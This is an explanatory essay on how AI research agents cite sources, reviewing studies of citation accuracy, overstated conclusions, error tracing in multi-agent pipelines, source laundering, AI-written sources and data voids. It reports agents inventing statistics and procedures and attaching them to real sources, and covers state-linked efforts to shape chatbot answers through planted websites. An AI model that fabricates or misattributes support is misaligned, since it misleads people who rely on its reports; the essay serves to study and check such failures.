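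The paper also reports the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, from 12.5 percent for OpenAI's agent to 97.5 percent for Perplexity's. These figures are doubtful. For three of the seven systems in the table, including OpenAI's agent, the share of unsupported statements is exactly 100 minus the share of relevant statements, though the definitions don't require the two to add up to 100. The researchers may have calculated one from the other by mistake. Perplexity's 97.5 percent is also hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0 percent, because every accurate citation gives a statement at least one supporting source.

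The judge is another weakness. On 100 test cases, its verdicts correlated at 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the researchers call moderate. Its instructions allow three verdicts (full, partial or no support), but the grid has only two values, and the paper doesn't explain which one partial support receives. For Claude Opus 5 in the medical test, the result would be either 37 or 98 percent depending on that choice alone.

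Of the 303 questions, 168 came from a website that presents both sides of public debates. The researchers called an answer one-sided if it did not include statements both for and against the position in the question. One-sided answers made up 54.7 percent of those from OpenAI's agent and 94.8 percent of those from Microsoft's Copilot, while one of You.com's agents gave none. OpenAI's agent gave reasons for banning bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and reasons against a ban when asked why we should not.

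An agent given a question that begins "why should we" has been asked for reasons on only one side. An adviser who asks why the city should ban e-bike charging could therefore receive a report in which every citation is sound but half the evidence is missing. Citation recall and citation precision would not detect the omission. The adviser can check for it with little effort by asking the agent the opposite question and comparing the two reports.

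### Conclusions stronger than their evidence

A report can also mention both sides and still draw too strong a conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues call this smoothing. A smoothed claim is based on several pieces of evidence, at least some of which support it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. In one of their examples, an agent concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than another. A paper it cited reported that human raters preferred a system using the first method to its rival, but that system scored lower than the rival on an automatic test in the paper's table. Someone who checked only whether the paper contained support for the conclusion would have accepted the conclusion.

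The researchers' program, SmoothScore, extracts a report's main conclusions and gathers the text of every document the report cites. For each conclusion, one agent collects supporting evidence and another searches the same documents for exceptions, limits and contrary results. The program groups this evidence by topic, and an LLM judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading and 4 or more as severe.

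They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. These are the results for the largest set, with 63 to 65 reports per system:

| System | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
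| DR Tulu (open agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The rates in the middle column may be too high. Two people scored 73 of the claims by the same rules, and one of them gave a 3 or more to only 62 percent of the claims that the judge had scored that high. The two people gave the same score to 58 percent of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96 percent. Whether a conclusion overstates mixed evidence is partly a matter of opinion, but the differences between systems are too large for disagreements in scoring to explain them all.

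One likely cause of smoothing is that the agents had hardly read their sources, and search snippets seldom include a study's exceptions and limits. On the same set of questions, GPT Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited, or 19 percent, and otherwise relied on snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458, or 2 percent. Each wrote more than 40 of its 65 reports without opening any pages.

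To test this explanation, the researchers had both models write the reports again with the full text of the documents they had cited, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence, or with both. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 61 percent to 51 with the documents, 44 with the instructions and 25 with both. For GPT Luna, it fell from 29 percent to 23, 26 and 12, respectively. The models often kept their main conclusions but stated them more carefully. In a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, an agent had first written that protection of old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic", although its sources also supported freezing parts of the system outright. The new version listed both as options.

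Users of commercial agents can add such instructions themselves, but they usually can't force the agent to read its sources. Any conclusion that rests on pages missing from the agent's log is provisional until someone has read them.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, examined the web sources that language models cite when answering health questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that at least half of the responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that this happened even when the links worked, including for models that retrieved documents before answering.

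It is tempting to combine all these results into one error rate for AI research. The studies measured different things, however:

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cited but Not Verified* | Each pairing of a sentence and a citation | Cited web page | 39–77% supported |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Each pairing of a statement and a citation | Cited web page | 39–79% supported (agents) |
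| *OpenBioRQ* | Citations | Title and abstract | 4–41% fully supportive |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sentences with a clinical claim | Quotations only | 13–78% fully supported |
| SourceCheckup | Whole responses | Cited web sources | At least half not fully supported |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Main conclusions | All documents the report cites | 27–93% overstated |
| Luo and colleagues | Financial claims | Official filings | 1.2–1.8% contradicted |

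The same reports can look excellent or poor depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per report. In the investment memos, the filings contradicted only 1.17 to 1.77 percent of the claims, depending on the system, but 37 to 41 percent of the memos contained at least one such claim. If each of *n* claims has the same independent probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For Claude's memos, with about 50 claims each and an error rate of 1.28 percent, the formula gives 47 percent. The actual share was 41 percent because errors tended to occur together in the same memos.

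The memo rates are also low because they count only direct contradictions, and because the agents received the right documents instead of having to find them. The researchers could not verify another 5 to 11 percent of the claims and did not count these as errors. Their human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 contradictions. The preprint's audit of the claims labelled "verified" still has placeholders instead of results, so its figures for correct claims are not yet usable.

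The result also depends on which model is the judge. The share of wrong papers and trials in *OpenBioRQ* was 15.9 percent with GLM-5.1 as the judge and 10.6 percent with Claude Opus 4.7.

The task also affects how often sources fail to support claims. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 averaged 13.3 unsupported-claim errors per report when it had to gather a wide range of information, compared with 43.8 when it had to analyse a market. The benchmark counts one error for every source that fails to support a claim, so a single claim with five bad citations counts as five errors.

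Differences between models are just as large. *Cited but Not Verified* reports a range from 39 to 77 percent. The products in *DeepTRACE* are also more than a year old.

People who use these figures should look for a study whose unit of counting fits their decision. If they will act on a single number, they need to know how often individual claims fail, but if they must approve a whole report, they need to know the chance that it contains at least one serious error. That chance can be high even when nearly every claim is correct.

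## Where in the agent's work errors enter

An editor can correct a failed citation without knowing how the error arose, but anyone relying on the rest of the report needs to know, because the same fault may affect other sentences. If an agent's note misstated an article, every sentence that draws on the note is suspect, whereas a slip in the final wording may affect only one.

### What happens at a handover

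Many open-source research agents consist of searchers, researchers and an orchestrator. Commercial products divide the work similarly. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans the research and launches several searchers at once.

In AI-Q, an open-source agent from the chip company Nvidia, a search service returns excerpts from its top three results and a short answer that summarises all three. A researcher agent turns the results of several searches into a note of about a page and attaches the excerpts from the sources it cites. The orchestrator then writes the report from the notes, a plan and a list of source titles and addresses. Each step leaves out some of the text and is another point where the model can drop a citation or attach the wrong one.

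Hirsch and colleagues followed one unsupported claim through all three steps. The search service's answer included the claim that a US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon would put its tracking data into shared databases. None of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the addresses of two real articles. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's notes faithfully and cited three articles.

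A handover can also make a fabrication harder to spot. In another case, the researcher made up a procedure, including commands, for scheduling capacity on a Google cloud service, and cited the service's real manual. The orchestrator shortened this to a general claim that the service supports such schedules, so the report no longer contained the commands that a reader could have checked against the manual.

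### Judging each agent by what it received

Comparing a finished report with its sources reveals that a claim fails but not which agent caused the failure. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each agent's output only with that agent's own inputs, and assume that those inputs are correct. An agent that accurately repeats a false note passes the test. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, examines one sentence at a time:

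1. **Find the support.** The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. **Find the citations for those passages.** A citation may stand beside a passage or elsewhere in the same note.
3. **Remove the passages that have no citation.** If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
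4. **Find the sentence's own citations.** If it has none, the error is a missing citation.
5. **Compare the two sets of citations.** The judge keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is an incomplete citation. Otherwise the sentence passes.

The judge would label the writer's sentence in the e-bike example a hallucination because the note gave a percentage of fatal fires and the writer applied it to all fires. In a real case of a missing citation, AI-Q's orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and dropped the link to the letter.

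A claim that this test labels a "hallucination" may still be true, and its source may even support it. For example, a sentence about a Japanese study of food safety included two details that were missing from the orchestrator's inputs, but the cited page discussed some of this material. The model may have known the study from its training.

To trace an error in a finished report, the researchers start with a sentence that its cited pages don't support and test the orchestrator's step. If that step fails, they attribute the error to the orchestrator and stop. If it passes, they test the agent that wrote the supporting passage, and keep working backward until they find an error or reach an original page.

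### Error rates inside three systems

Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source agents on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. They used 20 of the benchmark's tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each task. In MS-Agent, a separate reporter drafts the chapters and the orchestrator edits them.

| System | Agent and output | Model | With an error |
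|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, excerpts | Search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, excerpts | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
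| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

For excerpts, an error means that cutting the text out of its page removed context it needed.

Agents that combine several pages make far more errors than agents that handle one page at a time. Differences between models explain part of this, since AI-Q and MS-Agent give their weaker models the earlier steps. But TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and its error rate still rises from 14.9 percent for single pages to 92.5 percent for the report. That comparison exaggerates the rise somewhat, because TrajectoryKit's notes carry no citations, so the test treats each sentence in them as citing every source the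 researcher found.

AI-Q's researcher made an error in 70.8 percent of its sampled sentences, and the orchestrator in 30.9 percent. But 200 of the roughly 236 errors in AI-Q's finished reports (84.7 percent) were traced to the orchestrator.

The apparent contradiction has three causes. First, the first rate covers everything in the notes, much of which the orchestrator leaves out of the report. Second, the tracing works backward from the report and stops at the first error. In the e-bike example, it would stop at the writer's omission of the word "fatal" and never reach the note, which had left out the six-month period. Third, if a researcher omits a citation and the orchestrator uses the passage anyway, the method counts this as the orchestrator's error. The 84.7 percent is therefore the share of failures in which the orchestrator made a mistake, and bad notes may have contributed to many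 of them.

Most of AI-Q's final errors were citation mistakes, and about 31 percent were hallucinations. For TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. Its citation recall was 7.1 percent, compared with 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 58.7 percent for AI-Q. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality, so a high rank on such a leaderboard is weak evidence of good sourcing.

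Some of MS-Agent's failures occur simply because its final reports cite the system's internal note numbers, which readers can't open. A program could replace each number with the addresses stored in that note.

### How often people agree with the judge

All these rates depend on the judge, so Hirsch and colleagues compared its labels with human ones for 50 sentences. Two graduate students gave each sentence one of six labels, and a third settled any disagreement. The judge's label matched the human label for 76 percent of the sentences.

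Some of that agreement would occur by chance, especially if a few labels are very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge's kappa was 0.62, which implies chance agreement of about 37 percent, since (0.76 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) is about 0.62. The students' kappa with each other was 0.71, so the judge did only somewhat worse than a second person.

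The 76 percent is based on 50 sentences, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. The students' instructions cover only sentences from finished AI-Q reports, but the researcher's 70.8 percent comes from notes, where the judge's accuracy is unknown.

### Do early errors spread?

If agents build on their own mistakes, a checker should concentrate on the start of a run. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* using DeepHalluBench, a test of an agent's plans, intermediate notes and report. They ran agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce on 100 questions and sorted the errors into four types.

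| Type of error | Meaning | Unit | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding: fabrication | No retrieved document supports the claim | Claims | 9.8–15.1% |
| Grounding: misattribution | The cited document doesn't support the claim, but another retrieved one does | Claims | 7.5–21.4% |
| Noise-induced | The agent neglects relevant material it has found | Penalty, as a share of the worst case | 9.9–48.1% |
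| Intent: deviation | A step departs from the user's question | Planned steps | 0.4–3.9% |
| Intent: neglect | No step addresses one of the user's conditions | Conditions | 4.2–28.5% |
| Propagation | A step builds on an earlier unsupported claim | Planned steps | 0.2–1.8% |

"Fabrication" here means a claim without support, not an invented reference. "Misattribution" is narrower than elsewhere and covers only claims that an editor could fix by citing a different document the agent had already found.

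The rates would probably be lower for ordinary questions. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the questions because two other agents had made the most errors on them, and made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail. Google's agent rejected none of the unanswerable questions. But the judge is instructed to favour "supported" in doubtful cases, which lowers the rates for fabrication and misattribution.

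The paper calls error propagation "relatively rare overall" in its results section, but later describes a "domino effect" and presents propagation as a major cause of failure. For the later analysis, the researchers linked one unsupported claim to a later one if the first implied the second. They also linked claims to the planned steps that built on them. In the agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run.

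A link between two errors is weak evidence that the first caused the second. An agent that misreads a page may put the same false figure in its notes and in its report, and the program would link the two even if the agent took the figure from the page both times. The 57 percent also describes only where chains begin, not how many errors are part of a chain. The analysis covers three of the six agents, because the other three didn't show enough of their work.

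The figure of under 2 percent also has limits, because it counts planned steps and misses false claims that an agent copies into the report. The runs that the researchers audited by hand had about 155 steps each, so the measured rates would mean between one affected step in every three runs and nearly three per run, and a single wrong step can spoil a report. Still, propagation was rare even though it counted towards the score used to select the hard questions. In AI-Q, too, only about 36 of the 236 traced errors were attributed to an agent before the orchestrator, though the stopping rule makes that number too low. The evidence supports checking notes for inherited errors, but it does not support treating inheritance as the main source of false claims.

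The larger problem may be relevant material that the agents found but didn't use. They relied mostly on what they found early, even when later results were more relevant. They also favoured information that was repeated across many passages. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84 percent of the small groups of similar passages and 74 percent of the large ones. They could easily miss an important warning that appears in only one document.

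### Settling on an answer too soon

Agents often go wrong when they decide what their findings mean. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs on short-answer questions for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* and divided each run into stretches of work with a single purpose. Experts, with suggestions from language models, marked the stretches that contained an error. They found errors in 2.9 percent of the stretches spent searching, 60.5 percent of those spent choosing between candidate answers and 51.8 percent of those that produced the final answer.

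The definition of an error explains part of this gap. A failed search doesn't count as an error, but a final answer that only repeats an earlier mistake does. The rates therefore show where false claims affect the answer, which may be later than where they began.

One question asked about a snooker match and gave clues about the winner, the loser and the referee. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before it had checked all the clues. It then used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. In later searches, it looked for more support for the same match instead of considering others.

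Of the runs that reached the correct answer, 36.9 percent also contained an error, so a correct conclusion does not guarantee that the reasons given for it are sound.

### Passing on excerpts and forbidding uncited input

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. One removed the researchers' notes and left the orchestrator with only the raw excerpts attached to them. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions forbidding it to use uncited information. The figures after ± are standard errors.

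| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9% | 87.6 ± 3.0% |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1% | 94.1 ± 2.0% |
| No uncited input | 69.6 ± 3.2% | 91.0 ± 2.3% |

Both changes raised recall by about five points, repairing roughly one in seven of the failing sentences. With standard errors this large, the gain could be due to chance. A task-by-task comparison might show whether it is, but the paper doesn't include one. Developers still have good reason to try the changes, because they require few resources and left the quality score almost the same.

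The new instruction also changed the mix of the orchestrator's errors. Missing citations fell from 48 to 13 percent of its errors, but citation errors as a whole fell only from 70 to 60 percent. The other two kinds of citation error, incomplete citations and reliance on uncited input, must therefore have grown together from about 22 to 47 percent. The model may have begun to attach a link to nearly every sentence, whether or not the link supported the whole sentence.

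### Choosing quotations before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a more thorough remedy, which reverses the usual order of work. The model first selects passages from the sources, then writes sentences from them and cites those passages. This made the cited passages far shorter and cut the time people needed for fact-checking by almost half.

*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a public research tool in which a model first copies relevant quotations from each paper. Another step sorts the quotations under the headings of an outline, and the model then writes one section at a time from the quotations under its heading. Readers can often click on a citation to see the excerpt behind it.

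At first the tool could use only the quotations. When the search had found little relevant material, it discussed the quotations instead of answering the question. The developers then let the model fill gaps from memory, with the label "LLM Memory" in place of a citation. This suits safety decisions well if the model applies the label reliably, because an official can see at once which sentences have no source.

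With two versions of Claude, the tool scored 48.1 and 52.1 out of 100 for citation quality, while four other systems scored between 25.2 and 40.2. One of them, PaperQA2, scored 25.3 using the tool's search system, so better searching can't explain why the tool scored higher than PaperQA2. The tool's scores are still low, partly because the test treats every sentence as a claim that needs a citation.

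### Citing exact passages

A citation can point to a passage instead of a whole document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) had models follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation from it. The two small models they tested often cited the right document but the wrong passage. On questions from ExpertQA, one of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 56 out of 100 for documents and 6 for passages.

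The researchers then tried two ways of enforcing exact quotations. In one, a program restricted the model's quotations to words that continued the document's text. In the other, the model quoted freely, and a program replaced each inexact quotation with the closest passage in the document. The passage score rose to 27 with the first method and 28 with the second. But with Google's Gemma model on biomedical questions, replacement lowered the score from 29 to 21. These scores may be too low, since they compare each quotation with a reference passage, and another passage might support the claim equally well.

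An exact quotation contains words that are in the source, but those words may not support the claim, as Claude Opus 5's incomplete quotations from the medical guidelines showed. A program can confirm the quotation, so a person then has to read only a sentence or two, opening the full page when the quotation seems incomplete.

### Records for tracing an error

An outsider can't trace an error without a record of the agent's work. Hirsch and colleagues had such records because the three systems they studied were open-source, but they still had to write a separate program to read each system's log. TrajectoryKit's log lacked the original pages behind its search results, so they couldn't test the excerpts in those results. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the commercial agents' work from what the agents' websites displayed, and Grok's website showed no plans.

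An agent that supports safety decisions should keep at least the following:

- the user's question, the instructions to each agent and the versions of the models;
- every search and its results, in order, including results the agent didn't use;
- the text of each page as the agent received it, with the address and time;
- the exact input and output of each agent, including any shortening in between;
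- every draft of the report and every edit;
- for each claim in the notes and the report, the passage it came from.

Wang and colleagues add a claim ledger, which lists where the agent first stated and first relied on each claim, and which later steps reused it. In the e-bike example, the adviser could trace the sentence back to the note and then to the article, and see what each step had left out. The ledger would also show any other sentences that relied on the same note.

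Reading such records takes time. The seven experts in that study each spent more than 300 hours on the 2,790 runs, or at least 45 minutes of work per run. Programs can't yet take over the task. On 1,000 runs with known errors, they identified the first error in only 6 to 24 percent, and the best result came from a program that built a claim ledger. *AgentHallu* (2026) provides another 693 runs for testing such programs, each marked with the step that caused the error and why. For now, a person with a complete log can trace the few claims a decision depends on, but not every sentence in a long report.

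## How repetition makes a weak source look strong

An agent's log traces a claim back only to the pages the agent read, not to where those pages found it. A claim that began as a guess can reach the agent through a respectable-looking site. This is called source laundering, in which a claim of weak or unknown origin comes to look reliably sourced. It often involves circular reporting, where several sources seem to confirm one another but all derive from one origin.

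A laundered claim can pass both checks described so far, because every link may open and every cited page may contain it. To catch it, the checker has to ask how each author could know it and whether the authors learned it independently.

### From a forum post to an official report

In the e-bike example, suppose the adviser also asks the agent what causes the fires.

1. **Publication.** An anonymous cyclist guesses on a forum that cheap replacement chargers cause "maybe half" of e-bike fires.
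2. **Copying.** A shop that sells branded chargers writes on its blog that half of all e-bike fires come from cheap ones. It drops the word "maybe" and doesn't mention the forum.
3. **AI summary.** A website that publishes AI-written safety guides draws on the blog. Its guide reads, "Research suggests that 50 percent of e-bike fires involve non-original chargers."
4. **Citation by an agent.** The adviser's agent finds the blog and the guide, and writes that "multiple sources" blame cheap chargers for half the fires. It links to both.
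5. **Citation of the agent's report.** The council puts the report on its website. Another city's agent finds it there and cites the council.

Nobody in this chain had to lie for the claim to reach a government website. Each writer trusted the one before, and nobody examined a charger. If a newspaper then quotes the council, and the cyclist links to the newspaper as proof, the cyclist is citing a repetition of their own claim.

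Repetition made weak sources look strong long before AI research agents existed. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a Latin American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. By 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker*, the name had appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book published by the University of Chicago, and Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* as evidence for it. Anyone who compared Wikipedia with the newspapers would have concluded that several professional publications confirmed the name.

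Randall found no use of the name online from before Breves's edit, which showed that the name was invented. A checker can test a suspicious claim the same way, by looking for the earliest page that makes it and then asking what evidence that page's author had.

### What three reports are worth

How much several reports should raise confidence in a claim depends on whether they are independent. For example, a claim might start with a 10 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report might be four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds by four for each independent report. Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 9, which is a probability of 64/73, or about 88 percent.

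If the second and third reports copy the first, they would have appeared whether the first was right or wrong, so they leave the odds unchanged at 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One report and two plain copies | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| One report and two copies by writers who did some checking | 16 to 9 | 64% |
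| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |

The fourth row assumes that the two writers check the claim separately, and that each would always repeat a true claim but would drop a false one half the time. Each copy then doubles the odds that the claim is true. A newspaper that calls the fire department before repeating a figure adds evidence, even though it got the figure from someone else.

A reader who mistakes the plain copies for independent reports will be 88 percent sure of a claim that is probably false. With ten copies, the same mistake would make the reader more than 99.99 percent sure, although the correct probability would still be 31 percent.

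The multiplier of four also depends on the publisher. If a publisher would print the claim whether or not it was true, the multiplier is one, and a hundred of its articles leave the probability at 10 percent.

Research agents are badly placed to notice any of this. They see many pages at once, seldom with a record of who copied whom, and Zhan and colleagues found that they favour information that many passages repeat. A person checking an important claim should therefore count original sources instead of links, by tracing the claim on each cited page back to its source and counting all pages that share a source as one. Identical wording or the same unusual error strongly suggests copying, and historians have detailed rules for tracing it.

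### How often AI systems cite AI-written pages

Copying a claim used to take a person's time. A language model can now reword a claim with almost no human effort, which produces more copies and removes the identical wording that would have revealed them as copies.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search products cite AI-generated pages. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different sources from the answers. Their program could read the text of 19,154 of these sources. Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, classified 3,056 of those texts, or 16 percent, as AI-generated.

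That figure depends on the detector. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, though its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. It also recognised all 200 texts that the researchers had generated for the test. It did much worse on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, classifying 33 of them (31.4 percent) as human-written. Some of those 33 may have been written by people, since nobody knows who wrote each one.

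These results put the true share of AI-generated sources at roughly 15 to 23 percent. The low end assumes that Pangram catches all AI text but wrongly flags 1.5 percent of human texts. The high end assumes that it wrongly flags no human texts but misses 31.4 percent of AI text, which gives 16 / 0.686. The researchers call their figure of 16 percent a lower bound, and it is probably close to one.

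However, the test leaves out human writing that was polished by AI, which is common. All 200 human texts date from before 2022, when few people had a chatbot to tidy up their writing. Pangram flagged some papers in PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of medical research, but a scientist who has an AI polish a paper's English is still reporting their own measurements.

Readers can't expect AI-generated pages to be labeled. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that AI had written them and found none. Blocking the sites with the most AI-generated pages wouldn't help much, because the pages were spread across 1,754 sites, two thirds of which had only one.

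By the paper's counts, 27 percent of the sources Copilot cited were AI-generated, compared with 7 percent for ChatGPT. (The paper prints 27.8 percent for Copilot, but 1,614 out of 6,007 is 26.9.) Both figures are somewhat low because the totals include cited sources that the detector did not check. The paper also reports that the environment had the highest proportion of AI-generated sources of any topic, but by its own figures health was higher, at 16.3 percent compared with 13.3.

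One site in the results, factually.co, fits the last step of the charger example. Its home page describes it as an "AI-powered research tool", and Pangram flagged 28 cited pages from it, so a person who followed those citations would find another AI system's report.

An AI-written page may be accurate, but no reporter called a source such as a fire chief to confirm it, so its information about the world came from other pages. Until the checker finds those pages, it deserves about the same weight as a plain copy.

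### When AI articles become raw material

False claims can also pass from one AI-written article to the next. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), Yi Liu set up a small artificial community to observe this. Each of 12 facts had a false version that differed in one detail. For instance, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington in September 2015, and the false version placed it in Houston.

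Four language models wrote short articles for a general audience over five rounds, working from 12 texts each time. From the third round, Liu split the experiment into two branches. Two of the 12 texts were articles from the previous round in one branch and outside texts of the same length in the other. Each branch produced 96 articles in the final round.

| Final articles that... | Outside texts only | With earlier AI articles | Difference in points (95% interval) |
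|---|---|---|---|
| contain the full false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.3 (2.1 to 13.5) |
| contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 | +4.2 (−4.2 to 11.5) |
| present it as true | 22 | 14 | −8.3 (−22.9 to 6.3) |

Recirculation made the false claims more common. The articles may also have become more cautious about them, but the interval for that change includes zero, so it could be due to chance. One typical cautious article reads, "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This doesn't assert that the briefing was in Houston, but an agent shortening the sentence could easily drop "most community posts" and state the location as fact.

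The effect is modest, and the evidence for it is limited. Six of the seven additional articles came from a single model, Kimi. The two models that scored the articles had also written some of them. In both branches, the steady supply of outside texts included six false accounts for every two true ones, so 89 percent of the articles contained the false claim even without recirculation. The experiment is much more informative about subjects on which false accounts outnumber true ones than about ordinary subjects.

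In a further test, Liu replaced the false detail in the earlier articles with vague wording and changed nothing else. About as many of the next articles still contained the false claim without rejecting it. In one of the two runs, the count was 36 of 48 articles both with and without the change, because the outside texts still supplied the detail. A publisher who corrects one article can't expect the claim to disappear while the copies are still online.

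### Topics with little coverage

False accounts can outnumber true ones when hardly anybody has written about a subject, a gap researchers call a data void. If a government falsely announces that it has captured a village, its own media will report the capture, and other news organisations may have no reason to mention the village. A search then returns only the false claim.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on false or contested claims that sites aligned with the Russian state had promoted. Each model gave 128 answers, and about 70 percent of each model's answers repeated the claim.

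The researchers built the questions from known data voids, so this rate is close to the worst case and not the rate at which the models repeat propaganda in general. The sample may also be smaller than it looks. The brief describes only one question in detail, and the researchers asked it eight times. If they asked every question eight times, the 128 answers come from only 16 questions.

The "repeated" category is also broad. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude relayed the Russian defence ministry's announcement, then added that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media citing that ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. This is a good answer that applies the independence test correctly, but the brief counts it as a repetition. A more useful figure is how often a model presented the claim as true. Mistral did so in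 48 percent of the answers that repeated a claim (roughly 34 percent of all answers), and Claude in 28 percent (roughly 20 percent of all answers).

Mistral's eight answers on Volnoye ranged from reporting no evidence of a Russian takeover to presenting one as settled fact. Anyone relying on a single run would have received one of the eight at random.

The brief proposes that AI companies use an exclusion list to keep known propaganda sites out of their search results. Its publisher, the Global Disinformation Index, has an interest in that remedy because it has licensed a product called the Dynamic Exclusion List to advertising companies. It is a not-for-profit company that reinvests any surplus, but it still needs income. The brief does report a result that counts against the list. Excluding 191 sites reduced the number of Claude's answers whose searches returned any of those sites from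 30 of 34 to one, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition, 13 in the other). Unlisted sites may have copied the claims, but the sample is too small to tell.

Data voids can arise without anyone planning them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small study, found little evidence that Russia was succeeding in "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with material for them to absorb. It attributed most references to Kremlin-linked sites to a shortage of credible coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a much larger study for a NATO-accredited research centre, is consistent with this. The researchers collected 18,263 responses from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6 percent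 of the Russian-language answers, 9.8 percent of the English ones and 4.0 percent of the Latvian ones. The share did not rise as the election approached, and the researchers conclude that how the assistants search explains most of the difference.

An agent that researches a foreign conflict in one language may find very different sources from an agent that uses another. A checker can use this difference by asking the question in two languages, which takes little effort. A claim that turns up in only one of them needs a closer look.

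### Websites built for AI readers

Some organisations publish material with AI systems in mind. On August 14, 2026, Politico's lobbying newsletter reported a filing with the US Justice Department about the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website styled as a think tank. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), the American firm Piro created the site for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency and received $900,000 for its work. The site had published more than 100 unsigned reports about Israel and the Palestinians since August 6.

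The sponsorship is disclosed. A note at the foot of every page names Piro, which also files the reports on the Justice Department's public register of foreign agents. Piro's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg told Politico that the aim was to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record, and some of the reports contradict Israeli government positions. The agreement Piro filed does not mention AI.

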